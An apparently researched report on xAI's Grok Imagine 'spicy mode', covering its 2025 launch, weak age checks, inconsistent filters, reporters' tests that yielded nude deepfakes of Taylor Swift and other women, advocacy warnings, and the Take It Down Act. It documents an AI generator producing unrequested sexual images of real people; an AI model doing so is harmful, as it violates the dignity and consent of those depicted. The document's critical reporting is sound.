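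xAI disclosed little about its safety work in this period. In July 2025, the month of Ani's release, it launched the Grok 4 model without publishing any safety testing, and its representatives did not answer when Fortune (2025) asked whether a report existed or would appear. Google and OpenAI had also drawn criticism for releasing models before the accompanying safety reports.

Three senior staff members left in the weeks before the wave of images. According to Gold, they were Vincent Stark, the head of product safety; Norman Mu, who led the safety team for post-training and reasoning; and Alex Chen, who led the training of Grok's personality and behavior. All three announced their departures on X.

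Around the same time, Musk met xAI staff from various teams and "was really unhappy" about restrictions on Grok Imagine, according to one source with knowledge of the company, who added that Musk had long been unhappy about "over-censoring" on Grok. Gold does not report why the three left, and the timing alone is not enough to link their departures to the meeting. xAI answered CNN's request for comment with an automated email that read "Legacy Media Lies".

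The same source questioned whether xAI still used outside tools from Thorn and Hive to detect child sexual abuse material, and thought relying on Grok for this would be riskier. Thorn said only that it no longer worked directly with X, and Hive did not respond.

The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* summarizes The Verge's interviews with former employees after half of xAI's founders had left. One said that many people had become disillusioned with the company's focus on sexual content. Another said there was "zero safety whatsoever" and that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship. Musk said that some of the departures came from a restructuring to make the company faster. The second employee was exaggerating, since xAI had a few safety staff and filed reports with NCMEC, but the description of Musk's view matches what CNN's source said.

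Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, is one of the few people to describe his involvement under their own names. She told the Post that he often showed her messages in which he asked xAI's engineers to make Grok more "based". She has sued xAI over sexualized images of herself and is fighting Musk for custody of their son, so she has reasons to present him unfavorably.

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges in court that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety problems to the company's leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). Gadget Review's *AI Safety Engineer Claims xAI Fired Him for Raising Grok Concerns* adds that he accuses Jimmy Ba, an xAI cofounder, of ignoring safety directives. Kim's complaints concerned discriminatory content and information about weapons.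 If they are true, they suggest that xAI gave safety a low priority in general, but they are not evidence about sexual images.

### Whether sexual content brought in users or money

Musk came close to stating the strategy publicly in August 2025, when he posted that a "spicy mode" had helped earlier technologies such as VHS succeed, according to Gold. David Evan Harris, a lecturer at the University of California, Berkeley, who used to work on responsible AI at Meta, told the Post that AI companies were under pressure to show user growth and products people would pay for. Virginia's attorney general alleges a commercial motive in a lawsuit covered by Rankin (2026) in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. The company responds that it promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tools.

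The best-known figure on how people use Grok comes from an article by Grace Kay and Theo Wayt in The Information on June 25, 2026. Two recent xAI employees estimated that "well over half" of Grok's traffic came from pornographic images and videos, adult role-play chats and other sexual uses. Gruber (2026), a technology blogger, quotes the passage, and Bell (2026) and Herald Business repeat the estimate from the same article, so all of this coverage relies on the same two employees.

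They were in a position to know, and the estimate is more believable because even Grok's coding model received a significant share of requests for pornographic or nude imagery, apparently because it cost less to use than the general one. But "traffic" could mean users, requests or computing time. A person who spends an evening in role-play sends far more messages than one who asks a single question about the news, so sexual use could make up most of the messages while involving a minority of users.

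A large share of sexual content also does not by itself show growth. Such content could dominate Grok's traffic because it attracted many new people, or because people with other needs preferred ChatGPT. According to Herald Business, SpaceX reported in the filing for its share sale that xAI's models produced 10 billion images and 2 billion videos a month in the first quarter of 2026. SpaceX did not say in the filing how much of this was adult content.

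Grok's average daily downloads worldwide were 72 percent higher from January 1 to 19, 2026, than in the same part of December, according to figures from the market research firm Sensor Tower cited by Siddiqui and colleagues. Grok had previously ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT in Apple's chart of free iPhone apps. By the day the Post published its investigation, it was sixth in the United States, Dodds reports.

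The jump in downloads is only partly convincing as a sign that Musk's push worked, though both articles present it that way. It came six months after Ani's release and coincided with the undressing scandal, when Grok was in the news around the world. Some people probably downloaded the app to undress people in pictures, and others out of curiosity. Musk himself credited Grok's "up-to-the-second information". Downloads also don't show whether anyone kept using the app, which "user active seconds" was supposed to measure.

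There is even less evidence about revenue. xAI charged for full access to the companions and later for making images through the Grok account on X, so it could earn money from sexual use, but Siddiqui and colleagues don't say how much it earned. The strategy also upset some staff. Some engineers left after xAI assigned them to work on Ani instead of technical projects, according to The Information's account in Herald Business, and others were disturbed that Grok was generating pornography from real people's photos.

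xAI has since laid off around 60 people who worked on Grok Imagine, most of the team, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. That would be a strange way to treat a product whose sexual content was making a lot of money, although a company can go on selling an existing generator without the people who were developing the next one.

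## The design of spicy mode in August 2025

In late July 2025, about two weeks after Ani appeared, an xAI employee named Mati Roy wrote on X that "Grok Imagine videos have a spicy mode that can do nudity". The post soon disappeared, so Burga (2025) quoted it from NBC News in *Elon Musk’s Grok Will Soon Allow Users to Make AI Videos*. PetaPixel's *xAI’s Grok AI Lets Users Create ‘Spicy’ NSFW Images and Videos* reports that Roy also deleted a comment saying the tool would make photorealistic videos of people. NSFW ("not safe for work") is an internet label for sexual or otherwise explicit material.

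The deletions may mean that xAI objected to the word "nudity", or only that it objected to an employee announcing the feature early. The company kept the name and released the mode within days. Musk shared a thread of Roy's sample clips, which X labeled as adult content.

### Launch, price and free access

xAI had planned the release for October. The Grok account told people to download the app, subscribe and join a waitlist, as ProPakistani's *Grok Has a New “Spicy Mode” That Can Generate NSFW Content* (2025) reported, while employees and selected influencers tried the generator first. Subscribers got it two months ahead of schedule. MediaPost's *xAI Invites Grok Users To Create Not-Safe-For-Work Videos In Seconds* traces the launch to a post by Musk on Sunday, August 3. Other reports give August 4 or July 28, and the July date probably reflects the early access.

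Two subscriptions included Grok Imagine. Schwartz's *Grok rolls out AI video creator for X with bonus "spicy" mode* lists monthly prices of $30 for SuperGrok, xAI's own plan, and $35 for Premium+, the most expensive plan on X. Tom's Guide's *Grok launches AI image generator with a NSFW 'spicy mode'* lists annual prices of $300 and $84, but $84 is far too low for Premium+ and probably belongs to a cheaper X plan. Most early reports mention only the iPhone app, but Mashable's *Grok Imagine lacks guardrails for sexual deepfakes* (2025) also lists Android.

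xAI soon offered Grok Imagine for free. Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI’s “Grok Imagine”* (2025), a letter from a coalition of nonprofits to American law enforcement officials on August 14, dates free access to August 7, four days after Musk's post. The coalition wrote that the tool was free to "all users", but SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI opens Grok 4 access to free tier* (2025) describes a limited-time offer in the United States, on iPhone and Android. Nigam's *Elon Musk makes Grok imagine free worldwide* (2025) reports that Musk announced free access worldwide on August 16. From then on, a person could try spicy mode without giving xAI payment details.

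In the first week, Musk wrote that use was "growing like wildfire", with 14 million images one day and over 20 million the next, according to ETCentric's *Grok Imagine from xAI Offers Video Generation, 'Spicy' Mode* (2025). Ticong's *From Taylor to Scarlett* (2025) attributes to him a total of 34 million in two days, which is the sum of those numbers. The Hans India's *Grok Imagine AI Now Free for Android* reports a later claim of more than 44 million.

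These figures provide very little information about spicy mode. Ticong puts them under a heading about "clips", but Musk was counting still images, which would include ordinary pictures such as landscapes and cartoons. One request could also produce dozens of images, so people made far fewer requests than the totals suggest. Musk did not say how many images users turned into videos, or how many of those videos were spicy.

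### From a still image to a video

A user opened the Imagine tab in the Grok app and typed or spoke a description, and Grok produced pictures in a photorealistic, animated or anime style. The user could also start with a photo from their phone. At launch Grok Imagine could not make a video directly from a description, so every video began with a still image.

The user then chose one of four options for animating the image: Custom, Normal, Fun or Spicy. The Spicy option appeared only after the user had turned on NSFW content in Grok's settings, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025), an American privacy group that signed the coalition's letter.

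Grok asked users their age before their first spicy video. The coalition described two versions of the question. On a phone, a "Year Born" box appeared with 2000 already selected, so a user who accepted the default was treated as 25. On the website, the user chose between two buttons, and xAI had highlighted the one for people 18 or over. Neither version checked the answer, and a thirteen-year-old could get past the phone version by accepting the default year.

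xAI allowed thirteen-year-olds to use the app. In its *Terms of Service* (2025), effective June 9, the company warned that "certain features" might lead Grok to respond with dialogue involving "sexual situations", and urged parents to take care. The warning was about dialogue, and it came two months before Grok could make sexual videos. In January 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) found the app still rated 13+ on Apple's store and Teen on Google's.

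The result was a clip of about six seconds with sound effects and music but no speech. Several outlets, including Tom's Guide and SiliconANGLE, gave the length as 15 seconds. Six seconds is more likely, because the Grok account had announced six-second clips and Musk's demonstration was that long, according to Cyber Daily's *Grok’s new AI image generator can make NSFW content* (2025).

### What a one-tap setting changes

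Someone who wants a nude video from an ordinary generator has to ask for it in words, which the company can screen before the generator starts. If the company blocks the request, the user can give up or reword it. Either way, the company has a record of what the user wanted.

In spicy mode, the user supplied a picture and tapped a button, and xAI's software added the sexual direction. xAI has not published how the setting works, but a preset of this kind probably adds hidden instructions to the request. The user's own words could be innocent. Ticong, summarizing tests by The Verge and Gizmodo, reported that the mode produced nudity nobody had explicitly asked for. Screening only the user's text would not catch such a case, so the company has to rely on checks of the starting image and the finished video.

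The button also made it easier to generate a nude video by accident or out of curiosity. Someone who would never type a request for a nude video of an actress might tap "Spicy" to see what happened. That person bears some responsibility, since the name and the age question were both strong hints. But users could not know in advance whether they would get a wink, underwear or nudity, and xAI was in a much better position to know.

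A preset can be easier to control than typed requests, which users can phrase in endless ways. xAI wrote the preset itself and could withhold it from any type of picture. It could have offered the preset for invented characters and removed it whenever an image resembled a real person. xAI did something like this with uploaded photos, at least for a while.

### Whether spicy mode worked on uploaded photos

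The earliest evidence that it did is an August 3 post, reproduced by PetaPixel, in which an X user wrote that Grok Imagine had "undressed this AI model for me". "AI model" most naturally means a computer-generated woman, so this was probably not a photo of a real person. The user did not say whether they had uploaded the image or made it with Grok.

On August 5, Mashable reported that the spicy option disappeared for some types of images but did not say which ones. When the coalition tested Grok Imagine on August 11, the tool did not offer the option for real photos that users uploaded. It still made nude videos from images that Grok had generated, including images that resembled particular people.

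In the first half of August, xAI therefore probably withheld the spicy option from uploaded photos. This protected people who are not famous, at least from that option, but did much less for celebrities, whom Grok could depict without an uploaded photo. On August 5, The Verge's reporter obtained a topless video of Taylor Swift by animating a picture Grok had generated.

The restriction in the coalition's August 11 finding seems to have weakened later. PiunikaWeb (2025) collected complaints from Reddit users on October 29 that Grok no longer made sexual videos from uploaded images, which implies that it had been doing so. One user recalled that almost anything had worked before October 15. These anonymous recollections don't establish when uploads began to work, or whether people had used the spicy option or typed their own instructions under Custom.

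### Whether the filters stopped nudity

In the first week, reporters disagreed about whether spicy mode could produce nudity. Mashable tested the tool and found on August 5 that it readily made suggestive videos but would not show nudity, kissing or sexual acts. Schwartz also wrote that filters prevented nudity, but did not describe a test of his own. Tom's Guide, relying on early users, reported partial nudity. PetaPixel wrote on August 5 that users found nude videos "slightly tricky" to make but not impossible, and linked to a photorealistic example. The Verge published its Swift test the same day, and the coalition got nude videos six days later.

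Spicy mode could produce nudity from its first days, as Roy had said, but did not do so every time. A single nude video is enough to show that the filters could fail, even if they worked in other tests. Some variation is normal because a generator gives a different result on each attempt. The testers may also have had different versions of the app, since Musk promised on August 3 "an improved build every few days".

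Some of TechCrunch's more explicit requests came back as blurred images marked "moderated", according to ETCentric. In August 2024, xAI's limit for pictures of real women had been roughly nudity. A year later, the company offered a setting that sometimes went past that limit, and an employee had advertised that it did.

### xAI's acceptable use policy beside the product

The policy then in force, which xAI (2025) had issued on January 2, had fewer than 350 words by Mashable's count. xAI told users they could use the service as they saw fit if they used it "to be a good human", obeyed the law, harmed nobody and respected its guardrails. The banned uses included violating a person's privacy or right to publicity, sexualizing children, and "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner". Users who broke the rules could lose their accounts.

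This policy did not prevent xAI from offering sexual videos of invented adults, but spicy mode conflicted with it when the videos showed real people. A topless video of Taylor Swift is at least arguably a pornographic likeness, and a user could get one with a button that xAI had built. The company also told users not to circumvent safeguards, but tapping "Spicy" did not circumvent any.

xAI did not define "pornographic". Mashable saw a wide gap between that word and "sexual", and thought Grok Imagine "seems carefully calibrated" to exploit it. The suggestive clips that Mashable obtained fit this interpretation. The nude videos that others obtained fit it less well, because a carefully calibrated product would have stopped at the same place each time. Unreliable filters are a simpler explanation, although xAI still chose to release the mode with them.

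The policy also did not mention undressing, so a user who put a real woman in a bikini could reasonably have concluded that the picture was sexual but not pornographic, and therefore allowed. In the version of August 14, 2026, SpaceXSI (2026), as the company now calls itself, names "undressing or nudifying real persons" and bans altering anyone's likeness to show them in a sexual context, which would have covered the bikini pictures.

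Under xAI's terms, users were also responsible for everything they put in and everything Grok gave back, and had to cover xAI's costs if a claim arose from it. xAI similarly told people in its May 2025 FAQ that they controlled Grok's responses through their "choice of features". This position is reasonable when someone types out a request for something forbidden, but less so when the user picks one of four options and xAI's software determines whether a woman's clothes come off.

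xAI limited spicy mode in several ways besides its written rules. The subscription, the NSFW setting and the age question restricted who could use it, though the subscription requirement lasted only days. Withholding the option from uploaded photos restricted which images users could start from, and the blurring restricted what they could see in the finished result. There were also some limits on subject matter. PetaPixel reports that TechCrunch could not get a picture of a pregnant Donald Trump, though it is unclear whether xAI blocked the request or the image.

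There is no sign that xAI kept nudity out of the training data. In the FAQ, xAI gave violent content as an example of what it removed before training Grok, without mentioning sexual content. That fits the former employees' accounts of sexual material in Grok's training. Without such filtering, the later checks had to stop abusive videos.

Those checks could have been stricter. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told Mashable there was "no technical reason" xAI could not screen both requests and results, as other companies did. The "moderated" label shows that xAI was already inspecting finished images and deciding which to hide, so it could have used the same step to hide nude images of recognizable people. Doing so reliably would have been harder than Farid's remark suggests, since software must first recognize the person, but blocking all photorealistic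 nudity would have avoided that problem.

### How Musk and xAI promoted it

Musk did most of the promotion. He described Grok Imagine as an early test version "optimized for maximum fun", according to Ticong, and called it "AI Vine", after the defunct app for six-second videos that Twitter had owned. Around August 4 he posted a clip of a blonde, blue-eyed angel in skimpy lingerie, which drew angry replies on X, according to Schwartz. Mashable reported that Musk also promoted the spicy setting by name in the days after the launch.

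Musk presented sexualized women as a good demonstration of what his generator could do, though the angel was an invented character and he did not advertise the mode as a way to undress real people. Someone who saw the clip and then opened the app would have known to try the spicy option out of the four available.

Sex was one of several selling points for Imagine. According to Social Media Today, xAI called it the fastest and most fun video generator, and Musk promised a dedicated feed for the best videos. Schwartz writes that xAI pitched the tool to businesses that needed advertisements and to teachers who wanted to animate their lessons. Musk used a generated picture of himself to announce free worldwide access.

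On October 20, 2025, a business calling itself Grok Imagine (2025), not xAI, issued a press release announcing "Spicy Mode" as a new feature for people exploring "edgier, more visually daring narratives". The release came more than two months after the real launch and did not mention xAI or Musk, but BetaNews' *Grok Imagine launches Spicy Mode, for 'edgier, more visually daring' creations* attributed it to "Musk's company". The release's language about "creative freedom" is not evidence of how xAI justified the feature, even though it can sound like an official defense.

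### Changes from August to December 2025

About a week after the launch, X added a "Make video with Grok" option to still images in its app. Social Media Today expected many people to try the generator because it was easy to reach. The article does not mention whether the option included spicy mode. The option fell under different terms from the Grok app, because xAI's terms excluded Grok on X and referred users to X's own.

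On October 7, xAI replaced the first version of the video model with Imagine v0.9 and made it free on all its products, according to Startup Recipe, a South Korean technology site. Movement looked more natural, and people in the videos could now speak or sing with matching lip movements. These improvements would make any fake video of a real person more convincing.

Around October 15, Reddit users began to notice tighter limits on sexual content. PiunikaWeb reported that xAI appeared to introduce them in waves, so some people could still make sexual videos when others no longer could. Users said that by the end of the month Grok was rejecting even cartoon breasts. Some suspected that xAI wanted to placate Apple and Google, whose stores carry the app. xAI gave no explanation, and PiunikaWeb said the change might be a glitch.

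One user complained that they had uploaded an ordinary photo of two people sitting together and asked for a "normal" video, and Grok made the two kiss passionately. If this was typical, it suggests that the model still tended toward sexual content and that xAI had only made the later checks stricter, a change that can be made and reversed quickly.

In November, xAI let users make videos directly from text. On December 11, PiunikaWeb (2025) reported more complaints. One user called sexual content "completely dead", and others objected to sudden zooms and robotic movement. The site guessed that xAI was testing a new model and that the restrictions might be temporary. The next day, an xAI employee invited users to send feedback.

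All of this is based on users' online posts, though CNN's source said Musk was unhappy about restrictions on Grok Imagine, which would make sense if staff had recently tightened them. The December 11 complaints were about videos. About two weeks later, xAI added the edit image button for still photos on X.

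## The first tests of spicy mode and the warnings of August 2025

On August 5, 2025, two days after Musk announced Grok Imagine, The Verge published the reporter Jess Weatherbed's *Grok’s ‘spicy’ video setting instantly made me Taylor Swift nude deepfakes* (2025), which described her first attempt to make a video with the tool. It generated nude deepfakes of Swift although Weatherbed had not asked for nudity. Within ten days, other outlets had obtained similar videos of other famous women, and 15 American organizations had asked law enforcement officials to investigate xAI. The organizations warned that xAI could expose many more people by lifting a single restriction.

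### Jess Weatherbed's test for The Verge

Weatherbed and her colleagues chose Swift deliberately. In January 2024, sexual deepfakes of the singer had spread across X, and some posts drew 27 million views in 19 hours, according to Hawkinson's *Grok generating AI nudes of Taylor Swift without being prompted, report finds* (2025). X temporarily blocked searches for Swift's name. In BBC News' *Elon Musk's AI accused of making explicit AI Taylor Swift videos*, Weatherbed said her team had expected Swift to be "first on the list" if xAI protected any celebrities. Testing Grok with a little-known actress would have revealed less, because xAI might have protected only a few people.

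Using a new Apple account and a paid subscription, Weatherbed asked Grok for pictures of Swift at a public event. Grok returned more than 30, several of which already showed Swift in revealing clothes. Ars Technica's *Grok generates fake Taylor Swift nudes without being asked* (2025) overstates The Verge's account by saying that all of them did. Weatherbed picked a picture of Swift in a skirt and halter top and applied the spicy setting. The resulting video showed Swift tearing off most of her clothes and dancing topless in front of a crowd. The likeness was imperfect but recognizable.

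Before making the video, Grok asked Weatherbed once to confirm her year of birth and required no proof. The app had not asked when she downloaded it. Weatherbed lives in the United Kingdom, where a law that took effect in late July requires platforms showing explicit images to check ages by methods that are "technically accurate, robust, reliable and fair". Ofcom, the British communications regulator, told BBC News that the law covers sites and apps with AI tools that can generate pornography. A self-reported birth year hardly meets that standard, though Ofcom did not accuse xAI of breaking the law in the statement BBC News quotes.

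Grok refused some requests. When Weatherbed asked directly for nude pictures, of Swift or of people in general, she got blank squares. Grok made photorealistic pictures of children and offered the spicy option for them, but in all her tests the resulting videos showed only ordinary movement. Ars Technica adds that Grok apparently would not make Swift look overweight.

The refusals make the test much more informative because they serve as controls. Weatherbed could not get a nude picture of Swift by asking for one, but she got a nude video by choosing the spicy setting. xAI evidently had a safeguard against nudity in still images and had not applied it reliably to video. The videos of children suggest that xAI could also make the setting behave differently depending on who was in the picture. Swift's name was in the request, so a block on famous names would have stopped the test at the first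 step, without any need to recognize her face.

One such video proves that Grok could make it, but doesn't show how often Grok did so. When Weatherbed tried the setting on other pictures of Swift, some videos showed the singer swaying or gesturing at her clothes, while several stripped her. Weatherbed did not publish a count, and BBC News could not independently verify the results. Because she tested a celebrity whom Grok could draw from a name, her results don't show what Grok would do with a stranger's photo.

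### What other testers found

Deadline, a Hollywood trade publication, tested the app a few hours later with neutral prompts placing celebrities at a public event. According to InsideHook's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Now Generating Deepfake Nudes of Celebrities*, Grok blocked the first video of Scarlett Johansson with a "Video moderated" message. It did not block other pictures of her, and a video showed her exposing her underwear. Deadline got similar videos of Sydney Sweeney, Nicole Kidman and other actresses, though some were better likenesses than others. Timothée Chalamet and Nicolas Cage appeared shirtless.

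Gizmodo, a technology site, compared women and men more directly. Ticong reports that the women in its videos were frequently topless or fully nude without an explicit request. They included Melania Trump and Martha Washington, who died in 1802. Musk, Jeff Bezos and Barack Obama appeared only mildly undressed, even when the requests were identical. Firstpost's *Grok’s at it again* (2025) quotes Gizmodo's finding that a man would take off his shirt but "there's nothing more scandalous than that". Some of Gizmodo's attempts came back blurred or with a moderation message.

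Part of the difference comes from convention, since a topless woman counts as nude and a shirtless man does not. Deadline's results may show little more than that. Gizmodo's are stronger evidence of unequal treatment because some of the women, but none of the men, ended up fully nude. Testers can't tell from the finished videos whether the cause is the training data, in which sexual images of women are probably much more common, or the hidden instructions that xAI wrote for the setting.

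Other reporters, including those at Mashable and TechCrunch, encountered the filters more often. Mashable (2025) got no nudity, and TechCrunch got some blurred images. Most likely, a check on finished videos caught some nudity and missed the rest, which would explain all these results. The nonprofits' test on August 11 still produced nude videos, so xAI had not fixed the problem in the six days since Weatherbed publicly described how it arose.

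Henry Ajder, an expert on deepfakes, told Mashable that other AI companies had such problems too, but that xAI appeared to be doing less about them than its main rivals. He also thought it was releasing products faster than other labs. Ajder pointed out that safety work takes time, including adversarial testing, in which people try to make a system fail. But Weatherbed found the failure on her first attempt, so even a short round of testing would probably have found it too.

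### The coalition's request for an investigation

On August 14, the Consumer Federation of America and 14 other organizations requested an investigation of Grok Imagine from the attorneys general of all 50 states and the District of Columbia, federal prosecutors at the 93 United States Attorneys' Offices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law. The signers included Common Sense Media, EPIC, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer Advocates Demand Investigation into Elon Musk’s Grok AI Tool* (2025) made the request public the next day.

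The coalition relied first on state laws against AI-generated nonconsensual intimate images, which it counted in 38 states. It also argued that xAI might have violated laws against unfair and deceptive business practices by generating the sexual images, by training on people's photos without their consent and by designing its age questions to steer users toward claiming to be adults. The business-practice laws gave officials the most room to act, because a practice can be unfair whether or not the picture meets a legal definition of nudity.

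Some of the coalition's other claims were weaker. It suggested that the preselected birth year of 2000 might violate the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, but that law mainly governs collecting data from children under 13, not what an app shows them. The coalition also mentioned state age verification laws and the right of publicity, which lets people control some uses of their likeness.

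xAI was withholding the spicy option from uploaded photos at the time, so the coalition had to explain why ordinary people were at risk. Its answer was an argument about lookalikes. xAI does not disclose its training data, but the coalition thought it likely that the data contained many photos of real people. It cited a study that found 102 million such images in one popular dataset, including photos from school websites, LinkedIn and Flickr. Training on a person's photo, Consumer Federation of America and its allies argued, makes the generator more likely to produce someone who looks like that person, and spicy mode could then undress the lookalike.

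This argument works for celebrities like Swift but is much less convincing for private people, because a generator is unlikely to learn a person's face from a few photos online. A chance resemblance could still embarrass someone, but the coalition gave no example.

The coalition had a stronger case when it warned about the restriction on real photos. It wrote that removing this restriction was "a small moderation choice". xAI could make that choice at any time, and the coalition expected "a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes" if it did. The coalition considered this a serious possibility because Musk and X had a habit of removing safeguards in the name of free speech.

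The coalition asked the officials to investigate and "take appropriate enforcement action", and offered more evidence and technical analysis. It did not propose a particular remedy, such as suspending spicy mode or making the limit on uploaded photos permanent. Ben Winters, who directs the Consumer Federation of America's work on AI and privacy, called the feature "exploitative, unfair, and lazy" in the federation's announcement, and said the risk was especially urgent for children and survivors of domestic violence.

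### RAINN, Clare McGlynn and xAI's response

RAINN, the largest American organization working against sexual violence, published a warning titled *Grok’s ‘Spicy’ AI Video Setting Will Lead to Sexual Abuse*. It based the warning on Weatherbed's test and described spicy mode as part of a wider problem of people using real or generated sexual images to harm others. RAINN had campaigned for the Take It Down Act, a new federal law on such images, and wrote that "Apparently, Grok didn't get the memo" about the duty to remove them within 48 hours. That criticism was premature because platforms did not yet have this duty. The duty also applies to published images, and Weatherbed had made her video privately in an app.

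Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University who helped draft a British ban on making sexual deepfakes, told BBC News that the result was "not misogyny by accident, it is by design". She said that Grok had produced the video without a sexual request, which showed "the misogynistic bias of much AI technology", and that platforms like X could have prevented it but had made "a deliberate choice not to".

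McGlynn's first reason does not establish intent, since a model can pick up a bias from its training data without anyone intending it. Her second is better supported. xAI already blocked nude stills and kept children out of sexual videos, so it knew how to build such limits and had decided where to apply them. It also released a setting named "Spicy" with filters that failed in a reporter's first test. This is evidence that xAI accepted the risk that the tool would undress real women, which is less serious than intending it to.

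xAI does not seem to have answered the criticism. BBC News, Mashable and The Independent all asked the company for comment, and none of their articles includes a reply. According to Ars Technica, Musk spent the day of The Verge's article promoting Grok Imagine and encouraging users to share their "creations".

### The Take It Down Act as it stood in August 2025

President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on May 19, 2025, after the House of Representatives passed it by 409 votes to 2 and the Senate passed it without objection, according to the National Association of Attorneys General. Its two main parts are a criminal offense for people who publish intimate images and a removal duty for platforms.

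The crime took effect at once. Under U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a person commits it by using an online service to "knowingly publish" an intimate image of an identifiable person, including a "digital forgery" made with AI. For a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must prove four further things:

- The person shown did not consent to publication.
- The person had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting.
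- The image is not a matter of public concern.
- The publisher intended to cause harm, or the publication did cause harm.

The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the image shows a minor, for whom the rules are stricter. Threatening to publish a forgery is also a crime.

A user who posted a video like Weatherbed's on X might therefore have broken the law, though even that was uncertain. A reasonable person must find the forgery "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction", and Weatherbed thought that most of Grok's images of Swift looked slightly off. The image must also be intimate. Congress borrowed the definition from an earlier law, and it generally requires exposed genitals or nipples, or sexually explicit conduct, so a picture of a woman in a bikini would usually not qualify. When bikini pictures spread in January 2026, Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at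 George Washington University, told The Verge that the limits of American law were "pretty murky", a comment that the university's *Grok Under Fire for Explicit Content* (2026) repeats.

The Act did not clearly apply to the company that made the tool. Farid, the digital forensics expert, told Mashable that it "doesn't directly address the generation" of these images. xAI had arguably published nothing when the Grok app delivered a video privately to the user who had requested it. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a legal analysis for members of Congress, notes that Congress left "publish" undefined and that a court might not apply it to a message sent to one person. However, one federal court had interpreted publishing more broadly in a different context.

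The case against xAI would be stronger if the Grok account posted an image in a public thread, because the company's own software would then be publishing it. Prosecutors would still have to show that xAI published the image "knowingly", another word Congress did not define.

The second part of the Act gave platforms until May 19, 2026, to set up a process for removing intimate images. From that date they must take down an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The FTC can act against platforms that don't comply. X would be covered because it mainly provides a forum for users' posts, but it is less clear whether the Grok app would be. The Congressional Research Service identified a possible drafting gap, because the removal rules mention intimate images but not forgeries, though it thought a court might well include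 forgeries anyway.

Even a perfectly enforced removal rule would not have required xAI to shut down spicy mode, since a company can comply by deleting images after people complain and keep generating new ones. Franks also doubted that the FTC would use the Act against X. In Spitfire News' *Is Grok liable for sexual harassment?*, she argued that the agency was "fighting for Trump" and that the worst offenders had nothing to fear from it.

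State law applied more directly. Farid noted that several states banned creating nonconsensual intimate images, though enforcement seemed "spotty". This helps explain why the coalition wrote to every state attorney general. In Britain, existing law banned making sexual deepfakes only in some cases, such as revenge porn and images of children. Parliament had passed a broader ban, but BBC News reported that it was not yet in force.

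### What happened between August and December

Two days after the coalition wrote to the authorities, Musk made Grok Imagine free worldwide. In October, users noticed unexplained limits on sexual videos. The warnings, pressure from app stores or a technical change may have contributed to these limits. X still added the edit image button for photos in late December.

The authorities' response is harder to establish, because investigators often work confidentially. Ofcom told BBC News in August that it was working to make platforms adopt appropriate safeguards for generative AI. The best indication for the United States comes from Winters, the coalition's leader. On January 5, 2026, in Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026), he urged the same offices to "immediately and publicly open investigations" and asked what would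 lead to regulatory action if this did not. He evidently knew of no public American investigation.

The FTC declined to comment when Reuters approached it on January 2. Three weeks later, 35 state attorneys general wrote to xAI about nonconsensual intimate images, according to National Law Review's *35 State AGs Raise Concerns About Deepfakes with xAI* (2026). The coalition had written to every state's attorney general more than five months earlier. McGlynn (2026) made a similar complaint about Britain in *Elon Musk's Grok must stop facilitating abuse*, asking why Ofcom announced "urgent contact" with xAI only after Grok had depicted the Princess of Wales in a bikini, when images of other women had been circulating for weeks.

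### Whether the warnings foresaw the later abuse

Three experts told Reuters in January that the company had ignored warnings from civil society and child safety groups. In Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women and minors* (2026), Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's executive director, recalled warning in August that the image generator was essentially "a nudification tool waiting to be weaponized". Dani Pinter of the National Center on Sexual Exploitation called the abuse "entirely predictable and avoidable". Both work for groups that signed the August request, so they had an interest in being proved right. But the request supports them. In it, the coalition called spicy mode "essentially" a nudify app and predicted the flood of sexualized images more than four months before it came.

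In the August tests, reporters showed that Grok could make nude videos of celebrities from typed requests, whereas users in late December mostly altered still photos of people who were not famous, often to put them in bikinis. A University of Oxford expert comment (2026) lists the celebrity deepfakes among the warnings xAI ignored. The tests did show that the company would release a sexual feature with unreliable safeguards, but someone who had read only Weatherbed's article would not have expected strangers to use Grok to undress ordinary people in photos.

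The coalition did anticipate that. It identified real people's photos as the greater danger and understood that only a company decision protected them. McGlynn later told Dazed that "even the most basic risk assessment" would have revealed the risk, and the coalition had in effect done one for xAI. The coalition addressed its request to law enforcement but published the text, and at least three news organizations had already asked xAI about the celebrity videos, so xAI would struggle to argue that nobody had warned it.

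The coalition expected the abuse to start when xAI offered the spicy option for uploaded photos in the Grok app, but it came through the Grok account on X instead. Consumer Federation of America explained in January that the August product had "included friction for using real photos", while the Grok account would undress someone on command in a public feed. Users did not need spicy mode for this. Neither the coalition nor RAINN had mentioned the account in August, although one person who worked on xAI's image generator recalls that requests to undress people were already common by then.

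## How OpenAI and Google treated sexual images

OpenAI and Google, whose chatbots Musk presented as too restricted, also let people alter photos of real people in 2025, through ChatGPT and Gemini. Each company had a video generator too, Sora at OpenAI and Veo at Google. Both companies banned sexual images more broadly than xAI did. Some users got around those bans, but when Reuters reporters gave several chatbots the same sexualizing requests in January 2026, Grok carried out most of them and its rivals refused.

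### Rules on nudity and sexual content

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bars users from generating sexually explicit content, such as material made for pornography or sexual gratification, though the company may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work. Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* says the chatbot should not produce pornography or erotic content, but acknowledges that it may sometimes do so because its responses vary.

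Google says the version of Veo it sells to developers can reject requests for "sexual or suggestive content," which covers more than nudity. xAI designed spicy mode to make suggestive videos, which would have violated Veo's rules.

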